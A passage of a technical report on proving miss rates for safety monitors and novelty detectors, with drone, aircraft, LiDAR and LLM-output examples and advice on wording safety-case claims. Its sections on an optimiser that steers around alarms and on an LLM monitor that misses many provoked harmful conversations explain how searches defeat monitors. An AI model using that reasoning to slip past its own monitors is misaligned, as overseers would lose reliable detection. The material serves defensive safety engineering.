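The bound covers a whole run, because an alarm at the moment the person would have stopped the run counts as a success. The theorem does not guarantee any earlier warning, so users who need time to react have to label runs at an earlier point, such as when a collision looks imminent, or save the state from several steps before the failure.

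In one simulation, a drone flew through a room with pillars its planning program had no information about, and crashed in 52% of the demonstration runs. The researchers fitted the warning system to 25 crashes and repeated the experiment 20 times, with 500 test runs each time. Since about half of runs crash, a 20% limit on misses implies that at most about 10% of all runs should end in a crash without a warning. The average results met the corresponding limit at every setting the researchers tried.

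They also tested a drone that steers through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. They compared different ways of summarising the images, and the average miss rate on held-out flights was below the chosen limit for each. The same person's judgement defined the failures used for calibration and testing, so the result shows how well the system reproduces that judgement.

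### Detection rates without labels

Sometimes a developer knows that recent traffic contains some novelties, but nobody can say which inputs are dangerous. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies detectors that learn from two samples, one of ordinary inputs and one of unlabelled inputs that may contain novel ones. Liu and colleagues' 2018 detection guarantee uses the same two kinds of sample.

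Let $c$ be the share of clean inputs that score above a threshold, $m$ the share of mixed inputs that do, and π the share of novelties in the mixed sample. The mixed sample consists of novelties and ordinary inputs, so if $d$ is the detection rate, then

$$m = (1-\pi)\,c + \pi d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = \frac{m - (1-\pi)\,c}{\pi}.$$

Suppose 1% of the clean inputs and 5% of the mixed ones exceed the threshold. If novelties make up 5% of the mixed sample, the detection rate is (5% − 0.95 × 1%)/5%, or 81%. If they make up 10%, the same measurements give a detection rate of 41%.

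The two samples are not enough to determine which is correct. The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the share of novelties must be at least 4.04%. But it could be far higher, because novelties that score like ordinary inputs barely change the distribution of scores. The data therefore provide a lower bound on contamination, the kind that *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations* (2015) also derives, but the detection guarantee needs an upper bound.

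An upper bound on π is enough because overestimating π makes the calculated detection rate too low, so the error is on the safe side. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that mixed inputs exceed every threshold at least as often as clean ones do. They suggest getting the bound from knowledge of the field, earlier data, or inspection of a sample. Inspection may not give a tight enough bound. If an expert checks 100 random inputs and finds five novelties, the 95% upper confidence limit on contamination is about 10%, so the developer in the example could claim only 41% detection.

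The method then lowers the threshold until the estimated miss rate reaches the target. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the true miss rate exceeds the target by at most ε, the theorem requires each sample to contain more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\varepsilon\,\pi}\right)^2$$

inputs. With ε and δ both at 5%, this is about 315,000 inputs if a tenth of the mixed sample is novel, and about 35 million if a hundredth is.

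Those numbers are pessimistic, but the method does perform poorly when novelties are rare. Liu and colleagues simulated inputs with nine coordinates, shifted three or four of them in each novelty, and aimed for a detection rate of 98%. With 1% contamination and 100 inputs in each sample, the average detection rate was 71%. With 10,000 inputs it was 93%, still below the target because the mixed sample contained only about 100 novelties. With 10% contamination and 10,000 inputs, it was 97.5%.

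On six standard data sets, with a target detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate was between 3.6% and 26.9%. Detection was close to the target on the three largest sets. When the researchers erred on the side of caution and overestimated the contamination proportion, π, by up to one percentage point, the detection rate rose by one to five percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose by one to 34 percentage points.

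Like the conformal guarantee, this one holds for any detector that meets its conditions, but a poor detector will raise more false alarms. It also requires future novelties to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, though they can become more or less common. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for their main example, a survey of freshwater insects in which some species are missing from the training data, but not for settings where an adversary chooses the inputs. They say those settings need another form of guarantee.

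### Thresholds that learn from reviewers

Checking a deployed monitor's alarms produces new labels, but those labels alone aren't enough to measure the miss rate, because nobody checks the inputs that pass. Suppose an old monitor flagged 400 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, and a developer tests a new monitor on those 400. If the new monitor catches 380 of them, its measured miss rate is 5%. But if it also misses the 600 that the old monitor missed, its true miss rate is 62%.

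Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by also sending a random share of the unflagged inputs to a human. They call ordinary inputs "positive", so the false positives in the title are missed novelties. They note that thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs missed 60% to 96% of novelties on a standard benchmark.

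The system starts by sending every input to an expert. As the labels accumulate, it estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold. If the expert checks one in five of the unflagged inputs, each miss found there counts as five. Four such misses would represent about 20, and adding the 380 novelties found among the alarms would give about 400 in total and a miss rate of 5%. The system adds a safety margin to each estimate and lets inputs through only at thresholds where the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. The margin must account for the system checking its estimates after every input and at many thresholds.

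Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the miss rate stays within the limit from an early point onwards, provided the distributions of ordinary and novel inputs do not change. In their experiments, they used a smaller margin than the theorem's, with constants they had tuned by simulation. Those results are therefore evidence of how the method performs in practice, but the full guarantee does not apply to them.

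With a limit of 5%, the time until the system could let anything through unchecked depended on how common novelties were.

| Share of novelties | Inputs until the first usable threshold | Novelties among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 |

The system needed about 354 novelties each time. If only one input in 100,000 were novel, an expert would have to check about 35 million inputs before the monitor could take over any of the work. After that, checking one in five unflagged inputs would require almost 20,000 checks a day for a system that receives 100,000 inputs a day.

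The researchers also changed the novelties halfway through some runs. In simulation, the change raised the miss rate at the best earlier threshold from 5% to about 8%. The system exceeded its limit until it had seen enough of the new novelties. Using only recent labels shortened this delay but widened the margin, so more ordinary inputs went to the expert. Sending everything to the expert again once the system detects a change is safer, but too many novelties still get through before detection. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to update the anomaly score as well as the threshold, which can help when the original score separates the new inputs poorly.

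### Dangers missing from the sample

All of these methods measure detection on a particular distribution of dangers. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the kinds of danger that its examples represent, but 20% of the dangers that occur in use are of another kind, which it always misses. Its miss rate in use is then 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. More examples of the familiar kinds would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher miss rate.

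Feldman and colleagues tested this in the room with the pillars. They collected 25 crashes from flights that all started in one half of the room, set a miss rate limit of 5%, and then started more and more of the test flights in the other half, where the drone hit different pillars. The miss rate rose well above the limit. When a quarter of the demonstration flights had started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% however they divided the test flights. Having some examples of each kind of failure therefore mattered much more than matching their proportions to those in the test flights.

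The developer can measure the miss rate only on kinds of danger it already knows about. The total variation distance between the distributions of known and new dangers limits how much the miss rate can rise, but the developer can't calculate that distance without having seen the new dangers.

### Dangers that a search selects

An optimiser can make a measured miss rate irrelevant even when the kinds of danger do not change. Feldman and colleagues made the drone's planning program treat the region of states that triggered alarms as an obstacle, with a miss rate limit of 10%. The drone still crashed in 32% of 50 test runs, compared with 52% before, and the crashes were concentrated at the corners of the pillars, which the region did not cover.

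The planner was searching only for an efficient route, but if a route that avoids every alarm ends in a crash, it is a crash the monitor missed. The monitor missed at most about 10% of crashes, on average, when the planner ignored its alarms, but practically all of the remaining crashes once the planner avoided those alarms. Avoiding alarms still lowered the overall crash rate.

In a better design, the drone followed its original plan until the plan entered the alarm region, then switched to a backup program that steered it back towards earlier safe flights. This left the distribution of states unchanged up to the first alarm, so the calibration still applied there. Crashes fell to 14% of runs in the same test.

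The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a planner can choose among 100 dangerous options, and the monitor catches each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A dangerous option gets through 1% of the time if the planner's choice does not depend on the monitor, and 63% of the time if the planner always finds and chooses one that passes when one exists. Real options often resemble one another, so the monitor may catch or miss many of them together, which may bring the probability that at least one passes below 63%. A test on randomly chosen dangers cannot show how far below.

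To keep the probability at or below 5% with 100 independent options, the miss rate on each would have to be about 0.05%. By the formula above, a developer would need roughly 5,800 independent dangerous examples with no misses to show this at 95% confidence. With 1,000 options, the developer would need about ten times as many examples.

Choosing among monitors can also create a selection effect. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 test examples. If a developer tries ten such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 39%. That score then no longer supports the claim of 95% confidence. The developer can restore that confidence level by testing the chosen monitor once on new examples.

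### The case for broad test sets

Tests on known dangers still have value despite these objections. A developer who tests the monitor on many kinds of danger can rule out some ways it might fail, which a cap on false alarms cannot do. The evidence is stronger if people who did not build the monitor assemble the tests, because they are less likely to share its designers' assumptions about what danger looks like.

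The sample-size formula can also apply to kinds of danger instead of single inputs. If a test team could draw 20 kinds at random from all those that matter, and the monitor handled every one, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 14% of kinds. With 59 kinds, the limit would be 5%. Nobody has a complete list to draw from, so developers cannot use this calculation to certify a real test programme. But it shows why testing 20 very different kinds can be more informative than testing thousands of variations on one.

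Testing a detector on several different sets of outliers can also reveal a weakness that testing on one set would miss, as it did in experiments by Shafaei and colleagues. If the detector stays accurate on unfamiliar outliers, its developer has some reason to expect it to stay accurate on the next unfamiliar set, although no theorem guarantees this.

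## How to state a detection claim in a safety case

Most people who rely on a developer's claim about a measured miss rate will never read the proof. Published claims about monitors and controllers show that the wording can differ from what the theorem proves. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know which inputs the developer used for calibration, which error the theorem bounds, what the bound averages over, and what it assumes about future inputs.

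### A dispute over certified controllers

Suppose engineers run a robot's controller many times from random starting points and record whether each run was safe. The standard way to estimate the probability that a new run is unsafe from these counts is a binomial confidence interval. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 can give an upper limit on this probability that is correct in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. A fixed monitor's miss rate is the same kind of quantity, because each dangerous input is either caught or missed.

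Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that three papers from 2024 used the wrong theorem for this task. Lin and Bansal, Chilakamarri and colleagues, and Vincent and colleagues certified control systems with training-conditional conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the developer's own calibration set. That guarantee concerns the probability that a prediction set contains the next outcome. A set containing both "safe" and "unsafe" always includes the outcome but gives no information about b.

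The counterexample uses only two calibration runs. At the chosen setting, the method predicts "safe" if at least one of the two runs was safe, and "safe or unsafe" if neither was. For any level E fixed in advance, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least E² that the prediction will be right for at least a fraction 1 − E of new runs.

If E = 50% and a controller is unsafe in 60% of runs, the theorem guarantees a 25% chance of a prediction that is right at least half the time. The prediction "safe" is right only 40% of the time. The prediction "safe or unsafe" is always right, and it occurs with probability 0.6², or 36%. The theorem holds here only because the method makes this uninformative prediction often enough.

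Suppose that one calibration run was safe and the other was not, so the method predicts "safe". An engineer might conclude with 25% confidence that b is at most 50%. Coppola and Mazo object that b is 60%, so the interval from 0 to 50% can never contain it.

The example shows that the theorem alone is not a statement about b, but it doesn't show that the engineer's number is wrong. For one unsafe run out of two, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 25% confidence is also 50%, so that interval also excludes 60%. The 25% describes how the method performs over many pairs of runs. The limit is 13%, 50% or 100% after zero, one or two unsafe runs. It reaches 60% only when both runs are unsafe, which happens 36% of the time.

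Engineers can get the same guarantee from the conformal theorem if they fix the levels beforehand, claim that b is at most E only when the prediction is "safe", and otherwise claim nothing. If b is above E, they will make this false claim with probability at most 1 − E², exactly as in a binomial test. Coppola and Mazo say they have disproved a claim, which they attribute to Vincent and colleagues, that the method reduces to the Clopper–Pearson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. In the two-run example, however, the numbers are the same.

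They also criticize Lin and Bansal's procedure, which lets the levels depend on the calibration data although the theorem requires fixed levels. They do not recompute the safety figures in the three papers, so the size of any error in those figures is unknown.

The binomial form is still better for a safety case because a reader can check it from the number of tests and the number of misses, without interpreting a prediction set.

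### A controller with a fallback

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) bounds missed failures directly. In its main test, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and heavy rain or snow makes its estimates much worse. The monitor scores each image by how badly a second network reconstructs it, and an alarm makes the aircraft brake to a stop.

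The researchers recorded 100 runs in mixed weather for calibration. From each run in which the network failed, they took the first moment when its estimate was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. Their theorem adds a term for distribution shift to the bound of Luo and colleagues. If such a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor has raised no alarm by that moment is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

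where δ is a tolerance that the developer chooses, N is the number of recorded faults, and the last term is the total variation distance between the faults in calibration and those in use.

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and the false alarm rate was near zero even with a total tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have failed.

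The abstract describes a way to certify "a perception-enabled system deployed in novel contexts". The contexts are new to the network but not to the monitor, because the developer first collects example failures there. The introduction explains this, so the claim is not overstated, but someone who read only the abstract might expect a guarantee for weather that nobody had tried, where the last term of the bound is unknown.

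Sinha and colleagues make the opposite error just after the theorem, where they write that the monitor gives a "timely warning with probability at least" δ + 1/(N + 1). That expression is the upper limit on the probability of a miss. If it equals 10%, the probability of a warning is at least 90% when there is no distribution shift, but the sentence as written guarantees only 10%. Their final safety theorem states the bound correctly.

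Sinha and colleagues also prove that the response to an alarm is safe, which many detection claims don't address. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road, and had to land if its vision failed. Their controller crossed only after finding a route that kept a safe landing area within reach. A simpler controller that planned its landing after the failure came down on the road.

### A monitor for language models

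*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that lets the developer choose which error to bound. One model scores another model's output as it is written, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Calibrating the threshold on safe outputs limits false alarms (main text), and calibrating it on unsafe outputs limits misses (appendix). Each limit comes in an average version and a high-confidence version.

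The paper accurately describes the result as "statistical guarantees on the false alarm or missed detection rate", because the guarantee covers one rate or the other, not both. On conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor kept false alarms within the limit but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On a second data set, with a scoring model trained for that task, it caught nearly all of them. The guarantee was the same in both cases, so the difference in detection came from the scores.

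The experiments that control the miss rate use only mathematics problems, where "unsafe" means that a third model judged the final answer wrong. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but strict limits on misses caused many false alarms. A safety case could not apply those results to harmful conversations. The developer would have to recalibrate on unsafe conversations, which somebody would have to label.

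No theorem in the paper by Schirmer and colleagues limits how late an alarm can come, though a reader might also expect this of the bound. Their conclusion that real-time monitoring allows "intervention as soon as safety can no longer be ensured" is an argument for such monitors, not a proven result. An alarm at any point in the output counts as a detection, even if a dangerous instruction has already reached the user. In the mathematics experiments, the threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution.

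### A target that leaves out missed cars

A detector on a self-driving car can satisfy a limit on one type of error by making more of another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) studies detectors that find cars in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. Four networks examine each frame, and the system discards a detection when their outputs are too uncertain. The developer sets the uncertainty threshold to limit the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames.

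A system that discards every detection meets this limit, because frames with no accepted detections count as error-free, but the car's motion planner then receives no detected cars. Patel and Jung chose thresholds in one condition and tested them in another, for example from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. Transferred thresholds that demonstrably met a 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the motion planner.

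Even the evidence for the first target depended on how the study counted its data. When it treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests showed whether the threshold met its limit in the new condition. When it counted whole recordings instead, because frames from one recording resemble each other, only 5 tests did. For a 1% limit at the study's chosen error level, a developer needs at least 299 independent recordings to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. nuScenes, one of the two public data sets used in the study, has 150 recordings in its validation set.

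The paper concludes, consistent with its theorem, that a target met in one condition "counts as evidence under a triggering condition only after a test there". A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as heavy rain, that can set off hazardous behaviour.

| Claim | Calibration or test data | Error that the theorem bounds | What the rate averages over | Assumption about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
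| Binomial limit recommended by Coppola and Mazo | Independent runs, safe or unsafe | Unsafe runs | New runs | New runs come from the same distribution |
| Sinha and colleagues | First fault in each recorded run | Missed faults | Runs with a fault, and calibration sets | Same environments and controller, or an added term for the shift |
| Schirmer and colleagues, main text | Safe outputs | False alarms | Safe outputs, and calibration sets in the average version | Exchangeable with the calibration data |
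| Schirmer and colleagues, appendix | Unsafe outputs | Misses | Unsafe outputs, and calibration sets in the average version | Exchangeable with the calibration data |
| Patel and Jung | Labelled detections | Wrong detections among accepted ones | Frames or recordings in one condition | Independent frames or recordings from that condition |

Only two of these works bound misses, and their bounds cover only failures that the developers had already collected, not dangers in general.

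### Where safety-case frameworks put the monitor

A safety case combines a detection rate with other figures, so its author has to decide how much credit to give the monitor. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Their target is for the component to overlook a stop sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If the car never leaves German roads, missing fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images of stop signs supports the target with 99.99% confidence.

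But the car might cross into France, or the design of the signs might change. In the example, such out-of-scope inputs make up 0.05% of cases, and Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on all of them. Let f be the failure rate within scope, q the share of out-of-scope inputs, d the monitor's detection rate for failures within scope, and c its detection rate for out-of-scope inputs. Apart from a negligible term, their bound is

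$$\text{rate of unflagged failures} \;\le\; (1-q)\,f\,(1-d) + q\,(1-c).$$

With no monitor, out-of-scope inputs use up a quarter of the target, and f can be at most 0.15%. Suppose a monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures in a test. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but the safety case uses the lower confidence limit of 30%, which allows f to rise to 0.21%.

A learned novelty detector would affect c, but Kläs and colleagues leave it out of the calculation, which is the same as setting c to zero. They explain that developers can measure such a detector's false alarm rate but have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs from which to estimate its detection rate. They still recommend installing one as a last line of defence. A simple location check does count towards c. If half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad and the check catches 99% of those, c is 49.5% and f may be as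 high as 0.25%.

They claim 99.99% confidence in a result that combines two limits, each with 99.99% confidence. Without a further argument, however, they can claim only 99.98% confidence that both limits hold. The difference hardly matters here, but two limits at 95% confidence would guarantee only 90% confidence in both.

The usual form of an acceptance criterion can hide the problem of novel inputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines the criterion as a minimum probability of safe behaviour among inputs that satisfy stated assumptions about the environment. Inputs that violate the assumptions don't count, so a system could meet the criterion even if it failed on every novel input. Burton notes that a safety case needs a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation. A novelty monitor can support that argument only as far as its detection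 rate is known.

Engineers can also record doubts in the safety case from the start. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. Their template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. Throughout, they ask engineers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not be supported. A defeater may suggest that the claim is false, such as a series of missed hazards in the service log, or only weaken the evidence for it, such as the discovery that all the test hazards came from one building.

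Current guidance for road vehicles leaves the maximum miss rate to the developer. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in vehicles, requires the developer to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, and to report this to the team building the larger system. The specification also lists nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence. Neither provision sets a maximum miss rate, and Patel and Jung suggest deriving one from the risk that is acceptable for the whole vehicle.

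In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. At that stage, there are no transcripts from the finished model to calibrate a monitor on.

### Rewriting a faulty claim

Consider the claim "the monitor detects novel inputs with 99% reliability". Suppose it describes a monitor for a warehouse robot's camera, which the developer calibrated on 999 ordinary images at α = 1%. The 99% is one minus the false alarm rate, so it applies to ordinary images. Without further tests, the developer can claim only this:

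> On average over calibration sets, the monitor raises an alarm on at most 1% of ordinary images, as long as they remain exchangeable with the calibration images.

To make a detection claim instead, the developer has to choose a danger and test the monitor on it. Suppose the danger is that glare or dirt on the lens makes the robot's vision system overlook a person in its path. The developer stages 59 independent events with a dummy, choosing the place, the lighting and the kind of dirt at random from site records. The robot stops before contact every time. The claim can then read:

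> When glare or dirt on the lens makes the vision system overlook a person in the robot's path, the monitor stops the robot before contact in at least 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. This applies to the tested camera, software and threshold, and to conditions like those in the site records.

The new claim is longer and gives a lower figure, but a reader can tell what would prove it wrong. A complete detection claim needs six entries.

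| What the claim needs | Entry for the robot | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A defined hazard class | Glare or dirt hides a person in the robot's path | Nobody can decide whether an incident counts as a miss |
| A sampling procedure | Random choice of place, lighting and dirt from site records | The developer may have tested only easy cases |
| A miss-rate bound with its confidence | At most 5%, with 95% confidence | A perfect score on ten tests looks as good as one on a thousand |
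| The assumed frequency of such inputs | Ten events a year | Nobody can work out the expected harm |
| The response to an alarm | The robot brakes and stops before contact | An alarm that comes too late counts as a success |
| Conditions that void the claim | New camera, software, threshold or site, or a route planner that avoids alarms | The figure stays in use after its evidence has expired |

The conditions in the last row should include a limit on misses in service. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in ten events would be about 1%, so a single miss in the first year would be good reason to withdraw a claim of 0.1%. If the true rate were 5%, that chance would be 40%, so one miss would be weak evidence against a claim of 5%.

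### A harm budget

Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the danger occurs and how much harm is acceptable. With ten dangerous events a year, a 5% miss rate leaves

$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ misses a year},$$

or one every two years. If the site's budget is 0.01 misses a year, one per century, the miss rate must be at most 0.01/10, or 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the developer then needs 2,995 staged events without a miss instead of 59.

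Making the danger rarer may be easier. If blinds and regular lens cleaning reduce the ten events a year to one, a miss rate of 1% meets the same budget, and 299 events are enough. The developer would need evidence that the measures work and that staff keep them up.

The frequency is itself an estimate. If the site recorded ten events last year and they occur independently at a constant rate, the true average could be as high as 17 a year at 95% confidence. Meeting the budget would then require a miss rate of about 0.06%, and the combined result would hold with at least 90% confidence.

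A budget based on the alarm alone also leaves out failures of the response. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1% of events, but the brakes fail to stop the robot in time after 1% of correct alarms. The expected number of failures is

$$10 \times (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01) \approx 0.11 \text{ a year},$$

which is eleven times the budget. Even a perfect monitor would leave 0.1. Staging events that test the alarm and the brakes together, as in the rewritten claim, covers both with one limit.

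The budget also has to specify how many robots it covers. At a rate of 0.01 misses per site per year, a company with 1,000 sites should expect ten misses a year.

Dangers outside the defined hazard class need their own line in the budget. The tests provide no detection rate for them, so the cautious choice is to assume, as Kläs and colleagues do, that the monitor misses them all. If such a danger arises once a decade, it adds 0.1 misses a year, which is ten times the whole budget. No improvement in the measured miss rate for glare and dirt can compensate for that. The developer would have to make these dangers rarer or less harmful, for example by keeping people out of the robot's area or limiting its speed.
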